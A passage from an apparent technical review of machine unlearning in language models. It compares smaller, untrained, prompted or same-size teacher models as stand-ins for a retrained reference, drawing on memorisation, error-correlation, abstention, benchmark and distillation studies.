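Later work has confirmed the pattern and measured how it changes with size. In *Predicting Memorization Before Fine-Tuning Language Models*, Borkar, Mireshghallah and Smith (2026) fine-tuned five Qwen-2.5 models, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, on the same sets of a million short sequences. The 14B model memorised 93 to 95% of what the 0.5B model memorised, and many sequences that the smaller model did not. The number of sequences memorised grew as a power of model size, so a model ten times larger memorised about 2.5 times as many sequences from chatbot conversations, 2.7 times as many from code and 6.8 times as many from web pages.

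According to these curves, the 0.5B model would share a little over a fifth of the 14B model's memorised code, but only about 6% of its memorised web text. The curves are based on only five model sizes, and the uncertainty for code is wide. Still, how much a small model misses clearly depends on the kind of text, so a developer can't measure it on one kind and assume the result holds for others.

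Borkar and colleagues reach a more optimistic conclusion about forecasting than the 2023 paper. They trained a classifier on records of what the 0.5B model had memorised and used it to predict what the 14B model would memorise. Given one sequence that the 14B model memorised and one that it didn't, the classifier ranked the memorised one higher about 97% of the time for web text, 91% for code and 73% for conversations. However, its inputs for these predictions come from the 14B model itself, before fine-tuning. They include how improbable a sequence is under the model and how far a single training step lowers the loss on it. A developer can therefore use the small model to learn which measurements matter, but still has to take them on the large one.

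These findings are compatible with the high correlations in average loss. A memorisation test is all-or-nothing on a single passage, so it magnifies small differences in per-token accuracy. If a model predicts each token correctly 98% of the time, independently of the others, it will get all 32 tokens of a passage right about 52% of the time. At 90% per token, that falls to about 3%. Chance also affects which passages a model memorises, and its effects largely cancel when researchers average over thousands of questions.

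Small models should therefore be more useful when the forget set is broad. If a developer wants to remove all of virology, a pair of small models may give a decent estimate of how far the average loss should rise. If the developer wants to remove a single news story, the small models may have learned nothing from it, so there would be no difference between them to subtract.

### Whether weak and strong models make the same mistakes

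The comparisons so far concern how much a model knows, but a developer who copies a weaker model also copies what it says when it doesn't know. One rough test is to take questions that two models both get wrong and check how often their wrong answers match. They should usually match if one model's ignorance could stand in for the other's.

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong option when both answered a multiple-choice question incorrectly. They used data from two public leaderboards, one with 349 models from Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, and Stanford's Helm, with 71. On Helm, such pairs chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked at random. On Hugging Face, where most questions have ten options, they agreed 42% of the time, compared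 with about 13% by chance.

Those averages cover pairs of every kind, but Kim and colleagues' regression also estimates agreement for unequal pairs. On Hugging Face, it predicts that two models with accuracy one standard deviation above the mean agree on about 45% of their shared errors, compared with about 38% when one model is that far above the mean and the other that far below. On Helm, the figures are 74% and 58%. Agreement is slightly lower for pairs that differ more in size and somewhat higher for pairs that share an architecture.

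When a strong and a weak model are both wrong, they give the same answer far more often than they would by chance, but still differ in a large share of cases. Agreement may be lower for very weak models, because the Hugging Face sample came mostly from the more accurate end of the leaderboard. All of these models were also trained on data that included the topic in question, so some of the agreement may come from errors in web pages they had in common, which a model trained without the topic might not repeat.

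The wording of a question also affects how well a weaker model predicts a stronger one's mistakes. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time, often because that option looked attractive. A weaker model may therefore be quite a good guide when a question has one tempting wrong answer, but open-ended questions usually don't have one.

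Several studies find that strong models closely resemble one another. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, compared 130 models using a similarity score that discounts the agreement expected from accuracy alone. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. But the study compared each model only with others in the same fifth of the accuracy ranking, so the result doesn't show how a weak model compares with a strong one. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) examines forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on questions whose answers the models shouldn't know. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 typically found among human forecasters.

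Choosing a weaker model from the same family helps a little. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) tested fifteen open models with 1.7 to 405 billion parameters on true and false claims, reading each model's verdict from its internal activity. The correlation between two models' errors was 0.36 within a family and 0.26 across families. A different way of reading the verdicts gave 0.42 within a family and 0.35 across families.

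This evidence favours a stand-in from the same family with nearly the same ability. But training such a model without the forget set would take almost as much compute as retraining the strong one, which undercuts the main reason to use a weaker model. Using a stand-in makes more sense if it already exists, as when the unwanted material is newer than last year's version of the model.

### Guessing, abstaining and denying

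Two models that lack the same fact may still guess at different rates, as in the earlier birthday example. Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro (2026) studied this in *DeclineCraft* with 300 questions about features that appeared in the documentation of the video game Minecraft after March 2025. They checked the models' published knowledge cutoffs and tested whether any model could answer without documents, which would suggest that the model had seen the new pages.

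One question is how many armour points "copper horse armor" provides, and the correct answer is four. Gemma 4 31B replied that its documents didn't mention the item. Qwen3 32B said that it wasn't a recognised item and so would provide zero points. Llama 3.3 70B, which had no documents to consult, made up a value of eight. All three models lacked the fact, but a strong model would pick up a different habit depending on which one it copied.

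Across 27 models, larger ones answered more of the answerable questions correctly, with a rank correlation of 0.60 between size and accuracy. But neither size nor release date was significantly associated with how often models responded that they lacked the answer. *PhantomBench* (Jung and Gonen, 2026), which used more than 60,000 invented terms and names, similarly found that larger models often did not abstain more than smaller ones. Among six models with 7 to 12 billion parameters, the share of questions answered as if the invented thing were real ranged from 7.3% for Llama 3.1 8B to 73.3% for Gemma 3 12B.

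How much a model knows also doesn't determine how it responds when it doesn't know something. *KGHaluBench* (2026) reports that Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B each described 38.8% of its test entities correctly. Llama described another 30.0% falsely and declined to answer for about 31%, while Gemma described another 58.7% falsely and declined for under 3%.

If size and knowledge don't explain these differences, training and settings probably do. *Jais 3* (2026) reports that its six Arabic and English models mostly admit ignorance at every size, while most of the open models it compares them with nearly always guess. A single model can also switch between guessing and declining, depending on how long it reasons. In *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025), when the small open model gpt-oss-20b reasoned for longer on a set of factual questions,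 95% of its new false answers were to questions it had previously declined. By contrast, when longer reasoning stopped Grok-3 mini from giving a false answer, the model declined to answer instead 93% of the time.

Reasoning can also change how a model responds when it doesn't know something. Thakur and colleagues turned reasoning on and off in 13 models. When the models had no documents to consult, reasoning made eight of them significantly less likely to admit ignorance. Instead, they most often denied that the thing in the question existed.

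The retrained reference is trained with the same methods as the strong model, including those that shape how it handles questions it can't answer. A weaker model from another developer, or the same model at another reasoning setting, can therefore decline more or less often than the reference would, even if it lacks exactly the facts the reference would lack. The strong model's current responses to the forget set don't show how often the reference would decline either, because the strong model can still answer those questions. A better source, in the spirit of *Reference-Guided Machine Unlearning*, would be the strong model's responses to questions it can't answer, like the Minecraft ones. These would show how often it declines, but not which wrong answers it would give about the forgotten topic.

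### Strong models told to be ignorant

An alternative to using a weaker model is to tell the strong one to ignore what it knows, and some unlearning methods build their teacher this way. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, tested how well such instructions work. They gave nine models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, 477 yes-or-no questions from tournaments on the forecasting site Metaculus. Of these, 201 had resolved before the earliest of the models' knowledge cutoffs, so every model had probably seen the outcome in training. The other 276 resolved after the latest cutoff, so no model had seen the outcome.

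The researchers told the models to use only information available before 1 January 2023. The models had to simulate ignorance of the outcomes on the older questions, whereas they did not know the outcomes of the newer ones. The researchers scored each forecast with the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no). Lower is better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25.

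Without the instruction, the models averaged about 0.11 on the older questions and scored around 0.24 on the newer ones. If the instruction had worked, it should have raised the average on the older questions to roughly 0.24, but it closed only 48% of the gap. It did best on business questions, where it closed 91%, and worst on politics and geopolitics, where it closed 33%. Li and colleagues suspect that knowledge of heavily covered events, such as elections, is harder to suppress.

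Sometimes the leak was obvious. Asked whether a new country would join NATO in 2023, Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a probability of 100% and cited the Turkish and Hungarian parliaments' votes, which came after its supposed cutoff. But when the researchers asked the models to reason step by step, about 98% of the written reasoning did not mention later information, even though the scores on older questions were still too good.

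Li and colleagues never observed true ignorance on the questions that the models were pretending not to know about. They compared the same models' answers to two sets of questions, so differences in general ability between models can't explain the overall gap, but differences in difficulty between the sets could. To check, they looked at human forecasts from the first two weeks after each question opened. People scored 0.232 on the older questions and 0.243 on the newer ones, a difference of 0.011. The instructed models' differences averaged between 0.064 and 0.097, depending on the type of model and prompt.

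The human scores don't rule out every other explanation. Someone who had learned nothing since January 2023 would probably find a question about 2025 harder than one about 2023, because more could have changed by then. So a model that followed the instruction perfectly might still score worse on the newer questions. The human forecasters didn't have this handicap, because they knew the news up to the day they answered.

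Comparing two models on the same questions avoids this problem, but differences in their general ability can then affect the result. Questions that resolved in the last quarter of 2024 fell after GPT-5.1's cutoff but before the January 2025 cutoff that Li and colleagues use for DeepSeek-V3.2. On these questions GPT-5.1 scored 0.204 and DeepSeek scored 0.136, where lower is better. On questions whose outcomes neither model could know, DeepSeek did slightly worse than GPT-5.1 (0.23 against 0.21), so its lead was not simply due to better forecasting. Each model's scores also worsened sharply at its own cutoff instead of at a shared date. This is good evidence that knowledge of the outcomes leaked into the forecasts, though the check on ability covers only two models. The paper also lists DeepSeek's cutoff as December 2024 in one place, which would put some of the questions close to or past it.

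General ability is a more serious problem for another of the study's findings. Three models trained for reasoning had larger gaps than the other six (0.086 compared with 0.064 when answering directly). Li and colleagues suggest that this training teaches models to construct acceptable reasoning for an answer they already have. But the two groups differ in other ways, and the reasoning models may also remember more outcomes or use them better, which would give them more to suppress. The difference in gaps is consistent with both explanations.

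The comparison between GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek also shows that an older model can stand in for another when estimating an average score. GPT-5.1's score of 0.204 would have been a reasonable estimate of how well DeepSeek would have forecast late 2024 without having read about it, and a much better estimate than DeepSeek's own 0.136. But models with the same average score can disagree about every question. Suppose two events both happen, and one model had given them probabilities of 90% and 50%, while the other had given them 50% and 90%. Both models score 0.13, yet a developer who copied one model's forecasts to imitate the other would be off by 40 percentage points on each event.

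## Unlearning experiments with smaller, untrained or prompted reference models

Unlearning experiments can test a substitute target directly. Researchers use the target to modify a model, then compare the result with a model retrained without the forget set. Retraining is practical because the models or the forget sets are small. The targets range from the outputs of an untrained network to those of a full-strength model told to act ignorant.

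### An untrained network as the teacher

The method of Chundawat et al., which appeared at a conference in 2023, uses two teachers. The student starts as a copy of the original model. On forgotten data it learns to match a network with random weights, the "incompetent teacher", and on retained data it learns to match the original model. If $S$ is the student, its loss on an input $x$ is

$$L(x) = \begin{cases} \mathrm{KL}(T_{\text{random}}(x) \,\|\, S(x)) & \text{if } x \text{ is in the forget set,} \\ \mathrm{KL}(T_{\text{original}}(x) \,\|\, S(x)) & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

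One pass over the forget set and 30% of the retained data was enough, and the whole procedure ran about 70 times faster than retraining.

Their main test used CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, which they merged into 20 broader groups. They then removed one original class from its group, such as rockets from a group of vehicles. The table gives results for ResNet-18, a common image classifier. Accuracy is the share of removed photographs that the model still puts in the right group, and ZRF is a score explained below.

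| Removed class | Accuracy: original | Retrained | Unlearned | ZRF: original | Retrained | Unlearned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rocket | 82% | 3% | 2% | 0.87 | 0.93 | 0.99 |
| Mushroom | 78% | 4% | 1% | 0.88 | 0.93 | 0.99 |
| Lamp | 77% | 14% | 5% | 0.88 | 0.94 | 0.98 |
| Sea | 97% | 83% | 84% | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.98 |
| Baby | 93% | 82% | 77% | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.98 |

The unlearned models' accuracy is close to that of the retrained ones. The retrained model still recognises most babies as people because it has seen boys, girls, men and women, and the unlearned model does so nearly as often. This is surprising, because the unlearned model's teacher on babies guesses at random. But accuracy counts a narrow lead the same as a confident answer, and "people" probably leads only narrowly: the unlearned model's distribution for a baby becomes almost flat, while the original model keeps pulling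 similar photographs towards "people".

The ZRF columns support this explanation. ZRF is the zero retrain forgetting score, which compares the unlearned model $M$ with the untrained teacher on each of the $n$ forgotten items:

$$\mathrm{ZRF} = 1 - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathrm{JS}\big(M(x_i), T_{\text{random}}(x_i)\big).$$

JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, the average KL divergence of two distributions from their midpoint. A score near 1 means the model's answers look like an untrained network's.

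Chundawat et al. write that the ideal score is whatever a retrained model would get, rather than 1, since a model that forgets Boeing aircraft should still call most of them aeroplanes. Yet they treat the rise from 0.87 to 0.99 for rockets as a sign of effective forgetting, although the retrained model scored 0.93. The unlearned model's score is as far above the retrained model's as the original model's was below it. Across their ten tests on ResNet-18 and a second architecture, the original model's score was closer to the retrained model's in five, the unlearned model's was closer in four, and one was a tie. The original model's score was much closer for babies and seas, where the retained data support the forgotten answer most strongly.

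Using the metric to justify a weak teacher is circular, because the metric gives higher scores to models that resemble an untrained network, and whether the model should resemble one is what the developer needs to find out. Chundawat et al. suggest using the model's score on test data as a stand-in for the ideal score. This is sensible when the forget set is a random sample of records, because unseen records of the same kind are available. It works less well when the forget set contains only rockets, because the model has learned a great deal about everything in the test set, including rockets.

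The scores, which are supposed to run from 0 to 1, are also hard to interpret. Under the formula, a model that put all its probability on one of the 20 groups would score about 0.4 or less against a teacher that spread its probability evenly across them. The original models classified most of these photographs correctly but still scored 0.84 or more, so the published scores may be scaled differently. Comparing models' scores is therefore safer than relying on the absolute values.

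Removing a whole class produces the opposite error. A model retrained without one of ten classes never predicts that class, but the untrained teacher assigns each class a probability of about 10%, so the student still got between 4% and 10% of the removed images right on CIFAR-10. Chundawat et al. see this as protection for privacy, but it doesn't match the retrained model, which would have scored zero.

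The method did better on random records. After forgetting 50 records of brain activity from a seizure-detection dataset, the student classified 74% of them correctly, compared with 70% for the retrained model and 30% for an older method that trains on random labels. A student that averages over many random labels should produce much the same outputs as one that copies a flat distribution, so the length and intensity of training probably matter as much as the target here.

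Other tests are less favourable. A membership inference attack gave the forgotten rocket images a score of 0.52 on the retrained ResNet-18 and 0.00 on the unlearned one, and Chundawat et al. themselves warn about abnormal values like the latter. In *Source-Free Class Relearning* (2026), accuracy on ten forgotten classes was between 0% and 18% after unlearning with the incompetent teacher, but one relearning attack restored it to 70–98%. *RULER* also tested an adapted version of the method and found internal traces of the forgotten data that did not show in the model's outputs.

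### Smaller and better-informed teachers

Chundawat et al. also tried weaker teachers that needed less compute for a larger student, ResNet-34. When an untrained ResNet-18 replaced an untrained ResNet-34 as the teacher, the student's accuracy on forgotten rockets went from 1% to 15%, compared with 4% for the retrained model. Its accuracy on forgotten mushrooms went from 5% to 1%, compared with 2%. There is no clear pattern, and none was likely, because an untrained network has learned nothing, whatever its size. *Class-wise Federated Unlearning* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) also used untrained teachers, several of them, to generate labels for data that one participant in a shared training scheme wanted to remove. Its aim was to produce labels that carried no knowledge and were easy to learn, rather than to match a retrained model.

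In a more relevant experiment, the teacher was trained for one pass over half of the retained data. The divergence between the student and the retrained model fell from 0.04 to 0.02 for rockets, the result Chundawat et al. highlight, but rose from 0.04 to 0.08 for mushrooms. Two classes are too few to tell whether partial training helps.

*Forgetting Has Neighbors* gives a clearer answer and is the closest of these experiments to a plain test of a weaker model. It deleted half of the couch photographs from CIFAR-100 and used ResNet-8, a very small network, to supply target answers for ResNet-56. ResNet-8 never saw the deleted photographs. In the main version, it trained only on the retained photographs most similar to them in the large model's internal representation. In two other versions, it trained on either random retained photographs or the least similar ones.

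| Data used to train the small teacher | Teacher's accuracy on deleted couches | Student's accuracy on deleted couches |
|---|---|---|
| Most similar retained photographs | 47.9% | 53.4% |
| Random retained photographs | 0.3% | 20.0% |
| Least similar retained photographs | 0.0% | 15.9% |
| None (retrained ResNet-56) | – | 47.4% |

All three teachers had the same architecture and none had trained on the deleted couches, but only one had the right gaps in its knowledge. The others rarely recognised any couch, presumably because they had seen few or none, whereas the retrained model had trained on half of the couches. A small model can therefore imitate the retrained one if it has learned the retained material related to the forgotten items. This condition is hard to meet for an off-the-shelf small language model, which was trained for general use.

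The student did not visibly inherit the small network's general weakness. Its accuracy on the whole test set was 70.8%, compared with 72.1% for the retrained model. Students trained with the two bad teachers scored almost the same (70.5% and 70.6%), so most of that small loss seems to come from the procedure rather than the teacher. On new photographs of couches, the student got 43.0% right, compared with 49.6% for the retrained model, but both figures varied by more than five points between runs. The student also kept training on the true labels of the retained data, which strongly protected its accuracy on everything else, so this experiment tests a weak teacher only on the forgotten items.

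The same work explains why a wrong target does damage beyond the forget set. A model represents each input as a list of numbers, and similar inputs have overlapping representations, so changing the answer to one also changes the answers to others. In a simplified case, gradient ascent on one deleted item $x_f$ in a linear model, the extra error on a retained item $x_q$ is proportional to

$$\langle x_q, x_f \rangle^2,$$

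the square of their overlap. An item with an overlap of 0.9 suffers nine times as much as one with an overlap of 0.3.

Training on random labels pushes yes-or-no answers towards 50% on average. Training on all the retained items at the same time restores the right answers on those items, but the model can still get new questions wrong if they overlap with the forget set. If a developer uses a weaker language model as the reference, errors in its answers about a forgotten virus could similarly spread to questions about related viruses, including ones that nobody thought to put in the retain set.

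### Small models used only through their difference

Other methods use small models only to correct the strong model's logits. Most of the experiments use TOFU's 200 invented authors, each with 20 questions and answers. Researchers fine-tune a model on all 200 authors, then try to make it forget some of them.

*Offset Unlearning for Large Language Models* starts with two identical small models and trains one of them until adding the difference between their outputs to a large model's output stops the large model from answering questions about ten of 200 fictitious authors. To compare methods fairly, the researchers adjusted each one until its ROUGE score on those questions was about 38.9, the score of a model retrained without the ten authors. (ROUGE here is the percentage of the correct answer's words that the model reproduces in the right order.) On the other 190 authors, the retrained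 model scored 95.8, while the large model with the offset scored between 41.0 and 72.4, depending on the training objective. Training the large model directly with the same objectives gave better results on these 190 authors in every case, but two of the four offset versions did much better on real authors.

Models that matched on one score could also differ widely in the average probability they gave the forgotten answers. That probability was 15.2% for both the retrained model and the offset version that used gradient ascent, but 91.5% for the offset version that taught the small model to say it lacked the information.

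This is weak evidence against logit differences in general, because neither small model had learned about the retained authors but not the forgotten ones. The difference between their logits reflected whatever correction the unlearning objective produced, including its side effects.

*Reversing the Forget-Retain Objectives* trains its single assistant to give a flat distribution on everything outside the forget set. Subtracting a flat distribution changes nothing, so retained knowledge should survive. The assistant consists of the large model's own first layers (eight in the Llama-2 example, with 1.1 billion parameters). By the researchers' measure, the method lost none of the model's utility on TOFU, while the other methods lost an average of 17% for comparable forgetting.

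The assistant provides no information about what a model would say without the forgotten facts, as an example from the paper shows. The researchers removed a biography of Isaac Newton and asked when and where he was born. After ten rounds of training, the corrected model replied that Newton had never existed and was a fictional character. A model retrained without that biography would still have been trained on many physics texts that mention Newton, so it might get his birthplace wrong but would be very unlikely to deny that he existed.

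### Contrastive decoding and EASE

Suriyakumar and colleagues' contrastive decoding uses a small model that is clean, meaning it was never trained on the material to be forgotten. They corrected Llama2-13B with a pair of Llama2-7B models. They tested the method on TOFU and on the news part of MUSE, a benchmark in which models must forget BBC articles from after 2023. The Llama 2 models predate those articles, so a clean 7B model already existed.

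Cong and colleagues tested EASE on the same benchmark but with a different target model, so each method should be compared with its own retrained model. In the table, verbatim memory measures how closely a model reproduces the forgotten articles, and the two knowledge scores measure how well it answers questions about the forgotten articles and about the retained ones.

| Model | Verbatim memory | Forgotten knowledge | Retained knowledge |
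|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained Llama2-13B | 20.99 | 38.08 | 46.15 |
| Contrastive decoding | 20.50 | 36.38 | 43.87 |
| Retrained model in the EASE tests | 20.16 | 31.70 | 56.02 |
| EASE | 13.08 | 32.31 | 49.85 |

Contrastive decoding came close to its reference, scoring 0.5 points lower on verbatim memory, 1.7 lower on forgotten knowledge and 2.3 lower on retained knowledge. The retrained model's knowledge scores varied by about two points between runs, so only the 2.3-point gap is larger than that noise, and only slightly. Gradient ascent scored zero on all three measures.

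The 7B helpers, though, have more than half as many parameters as the 13B model and come from the same family, so this is close to the easiest case for the proportionality assumption. Suriyakumar and colleagues also corrected Llama2-70B with Llama2-13B on TOFU, a ratio of more than five to one. Forgetting again came close to the retrained model's, but general utility was about 62%, compared with 45% for the retrained model. Although the score is higher, this gap means the corrected model doesn't behave like the reference, probably because a helper trained only on the retain set further raises the probability of retained answers.

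Another reason for caution is that the best correction strength on MUSE was 1.0, the largest value tested, so the true optimum may be higher.

MUSE has no clean small model for its other part, the Harry Potter books, because Llama 2 had already learned about them and a clean version would have required training a new model from scratch. Many of the topics developers want to remove, such as a branch of virology, pose the same problem because every general-purpose model has learned about them.

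When no clean helper exists, Suriyakumar and colleagues suggest using a model that has undergone ordinary unlearning instead. In their tests, this improved forgetting over that model alone and kept its utility, as long as the ordinary method had worked reasonably well. It made no meaningful difference when the ordinary method was gradient ascent. The developer therefore has to start with a fairly good approximation of a model that never learned the material, which is what the approach is meant to produce.

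EASE needs no clean model, because both its assistants come from the deployed model. On MUSE, it matched its reference on forgotten knowledge and lost about six points on retained knowledge. Cong and colleagues highlight its verbatim score of 13.08 as the lowest of any method that left the model usable. But the retrained model scored 20.16, so EASE suppressed verbatim recall too much by the standard of counterfactual ignorance, which they defend.

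The same thing happened with 232 questions that Cong and colleagues wrote, each about one forgotten and one retained author. The retrained model's answers had an overlap of 0.282 with the forgotten material, compared with 0.245 for EASE and 0.315 for ULD, the method from *Reversing the Forget-Retain Objectives*. Cong and colleagues describe this as 22% less leakage for EASE than for ULD, but EASE is about as far below the retrained model as ULD is above it.

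EASE's advantage is clearer in their most direct test. For each forgotten question in one TOFU setting, they measured how strongly a model preferred the true answer to false ones, then compared the distribution of these preferences with the retrained model's. The KL divergence was 0.016 for EASE, 0.050 for ULD and 0.268 for a leading suppression method, though the uncertainty ranges for EASE and ULD overlap. In their wider TOFU comparison on Llama-2-7B, ULD came close to retraining, with overall scores of 0.60 to 0.62 against 0.63 to 0.64, but offset unlearning scored 0.06 or less in two of the three settings.

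EASE also depends heavily on which retained examples its second assistant learns. With the 40 examples most similar to the forget set, the corrected model scored 79.2 for ROUGE on retained questions. With 40 random examples it scored 4.1, so it had lost almost everything it was meant to retain. This matches the result with the couches, but here the model is a language model and the method uses a difference instead of a plain target.

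### Teachers of the same size

To avoid the general weakness of a small teacher, a developer can use a full-strength teacher and make it ignorant in some other way. *DUET* (Zhong, Yang and Zhu, 2026) uses a prompt. The teacher is the original model, with an added instruction saying that it has unlearned the Harry Potter series and should respond as if it had never known the series. The student is the same model without the instruction, and it learns to reproduce the teacher's logits for the teacher's most likely next tokens. Training also includes general questions, where the instruction should change the teacher's output very little.

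For Harry Potter, DUET needed only 100 questions about the books, without answers, and 100 general questions. The most likely first words of a reply included names from the books before training, and "None" and "Unfortunately" afterwards. Zhong and colleagues report that DUET made models forget at least as well as existing methods did, with negligible loss of general ability.

Such a teacher keeps the arithmetic, grammar, reading ability and unrelated knowledge that a smaller one would lack. By design, it is almost as capable as the student on retained questions. It also shares the student's vocabulary, as logit methods require, while a small model from another developer may not.

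The target in *DUET* is a refusal, which Zhong and colleagues chose because they consider a clear refusal better than a made-up answer. That is a reasonable goal for a product, but a retrained model would behave differently. It would probably have read reviews, news stories and jokes about Harry Potter even if the books were missing from its training data, and it would answer some of the questions. Asking the teacher to guess instead of refusing might get closer, but *Simulated Ignorance Fails* found that such instructions removed only about half of the advantage that forecasters gained from knowing the outcome.

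The hidden knowledge can also resurface during training. *Decoupling Knowledge Forgetting and Refusal Learning in MLLM Unlearning* (2026) uses a teacher prompted to treat the information as unknown, which scores answers that the student writes. If the student has already written part of a forgotten name, the teacher tends to complete it. Training the student to match the teacher would then restore what unlearning had removed, so the method first deletes the forgotten words from the teacher's distribution. This step would be unnecessary with a small model that had never learned the name. *CUSE* (2026), which also works on models that handle images, gives the frozen original model one instruction for forgotten material and another for everything else, which tells it to stay accurate and avoid needless refusals.

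*Attention Smoothing Is All You Need For Unlearning* (2026) alters the teacher's attention instead of giving it instructions. Attention weights determine how much each earlier word influences the next one. The method flattens these weights, so the teacher draws more evenly on everything in the text. This raises its loss on factual words much more than on function words such as "the" and "of", so it still writes in sentences but recalls facts poorly. However, the method weakens recall of all facts, without distinguishing those that the retained data would have supported. The teacher may also be worse at using facts supplied in the question, because that depends on attention too.

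A developer can also set unlearning targets without a teacher model. *H2DF* (Yao, 2026) uses the original model's loss on similar material it has never seen to set a target range for the loss on each forgotten item. Training raises the loss if it is below the range, and an optional term lowers it if it is above. This addresses the missing targets problem without making the model copy a teacher's weaknesses, but the range proved difficult to hit. On MUSE News, it ran from the 50th to the 90th percentile of the unseen articles' losses, so about 40% of the forgotten articles should have landed inside it if they had come to resemble unseen ones. Only 13% did, compared with 7% for gradient ascent. Yao also warns that poorly matched comparison articles would give a wrong target, however many there were. The method also targets only the probability of the forgotten text and doesn't specify what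 the model should say instead.

### What the benchmarks leave untested

None of these experiments compares copying a clean weaker model with using the difference between two small models on the same task. ResNet-8 was copied directly for images, while Llama2-7B was used to compute a difference for text. Suriyakumar and colleagues could have made the comparison by testing their clean 7B model on the same questions as the corrected 13B model, which would have shown how much the difference gained over the 7B model's own answers. Until someone runs that test, the case for using differences instead of plain copying rests mainly on theory and on the studies of how losses change with model size.

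TOFU would not settle whether a weaker model makes a good reference, because so little can be inferred about its invented authors that any model that hasn't learned about them would look like a good one. The retrained model had never seen these authors, and its ROUGE score of 38.9 probably came more from using stock phrases and repeating words from the question than from inferring anything about their lives. A small model could do that just as well.

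TOFU also adds its facts by fine-tuning, after the model's main training. *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM weights*, a post on the Alignment Forum, reports that unlearning looked more reliable on facts added this way than on facts from the main training run. This result came from only one dataset, though it was consistent across several runs. If it holds more widely, results on TOFU overstate how well any of these targets would remove something a model learned in its main training.

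MUSE News is a better test because real events are connected. In the EASE experiments, the original model scored 64.4 on questions about the forgotten articles, and the retrained model scored 31.7. Some of the retrained model's score may come from inference from retained articles and some from overlap between stories, but the benchmark does not separate the two. A weaker model would be a fair substitute for the retrained one on answers that come from overlap, but a poor one on answers that require inference.

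## Distillation experiments: what copying an ignorant model removes and what it leaves

The benchmarks above mostly measure an unlearned model's answers, but a model can answer as if it had never learned the material and still hold it in its weights, where brief retraining may bring it back. Distillation experiments can separate how a model answers from what its weights retain, because the researchers choose both the teacher and the student's starting weights.

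### Matching an ignorant teacher exactly

In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues took a model that had the unwanted knowledge and trained it to copy the output distribution of a retrained reference, which is the best possible target.

In the language setting, the models had 100 million parameters and the aim was to keep English and forget Korean. The knowledgeable model trained on a billion tokens of each language, and the reference model trained on a billion tokens of English alone. In the arithmetic setting, the models had 300 million parameters and the aim was to keep addition and subtraction but forget multiplication and division. The training data mixed equations and short word problems with English text, and the reference model trained on more English in place of multiplication and division.

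Each reference was the teacher for two students with the same architecture. One student started with the knowledgeable model's weights and the other with random weights. The training text included the Korean, or the multiplication and division, so both students copied the reference's behaviour on the forgotten material as well as on everything else. The KL divergence from the reference fell close to zero for both, so the three models' outputs were nearly identical.

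Lee and colleagues then retaught all three models the forgotten material for 500 steps, using about 8 million tokens of Korean or 2 million of arithmetic. They ran this attack at ten learning rates and recorded the attacker's best result at each point. The student that started as the knowledgeable model recovered the forgotten skill much faster than the reference, while the student that started from random weights relearned it at about the same speed. By the end of the attack, even the arithmetic reference could solve about half of the forgotten problems.

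If counterfactual ignorance is only about behaviour, the first student achieved it. That might satisfy a developer who lets people query the model but not access or change its weights, but it would not satisfy one who publishes the weights or sells fine-tuning.

A different substitute target won't solve this problem. Every substitute is meant to approximate the retrained reference's answers, and training directly on those answers left the knowledge in place. A weaker model's answers are a less accurate approximation, so there is no reason to expect training on them to remove more.

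The models were tiny, and Korean made up half of the knowledgeable model's training data. A fact that a large model learned from three web pages may be less deeply embedded in its weights than a whole language. Still, it would be surprising if matching outputs erased knowledge at larger scales when it failed under such favourable conditions.

### Copying into fresh weights

The student with random weights did well, but a developer normally has no retrained reference model for it to copy. Lee and colleagues propose Unlearn-and-Distill, which instead uses a model that has gone through ordinary unlearning. The developer first applies a low-compute unlearning method to the knowledgeable model, then trains a new model from random weights to copy the result on the original, unlabelled training data.

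The experiments used three unlearning methods for the first step. GradDiff is a form of gradient ascent. MaxEnt pushes the model's predictions on the forget set towards a uniform distribution, and RMU pushes its internal activations on that text towards a random direction. With all three, the distilled student resisted relearning better than its teacher, and in some cases it came close to the retrained reference.

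These teachers were poor imitations of a model that had never read Korean. MaxEnt raised the language model's loss on Korean from 3.5 to 12.4 nats, close to the 12.5 that a uniform guess over Gemma 2's vocabulary of about 256,000 tokens would score. A model that had read only English would not treat every token as equally likely when it saw Korean. GradDiff overshot further, to more than 30 nats. Yet students that copied these teachers still relearned slowly. The fresh weights therefore seem to provide the resistance to relearning even when the teacher is inaccurate, while the accuracy of the student's answers depends on the teacher. A model that answers as if it had never learned something, and continues to do so after retraining, needs both fresh weights and an accurate teacher.

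Compared with filtering the training data, Unlearn-and-Distill saves labelling but not compute. Filtering requires labels for all of the data, while the unlearning step needs them for less than 0.01% of it. The student still trains for as many steps as the original model did.

Knowledge can still pass to the student if the teacher suppresses it poorly. The original arithmetic model solved about 87% of both the problems it was meant to keep solving and those it was meant to forget. After unlearning with MaxEnt, it solved 80% of the first set and 1.3% of the second. After RMU, it solved 62% of the first and 6.8% of the second. The student that copied the RMU teacher resisted relearning less than the other students did, but more than its teacher. In another small test, a teacher unlearned how to tell stories involving trees, and the student that copied it was vulnerable to relearning.

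A teacher can leak knowledge even through harmless text. Suppose a company has data centres in Turin and Oslo, and the developer wants to remove all knowledge of the Oslo site. A sentence that mentions only Turin would pass any filter. But a teacher with knowledge of both sites gives "Oslo" a high probability where the sentence says "Turin", and a student that copies the whole distribution learns about both. The smallest model in a commercial family would probably leak in the same way, even if the developer had removed every sentence about Oslo from the distillation data.

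### Copying into damaged weights

Training a student from random weights costs about as much as retraining, so Lee and colleagues looked for a compromise. Their second method, UNDO (short for Unlearn-Noise-Distill-on-Outputs), starts the student from a damaged copy of the teacher:

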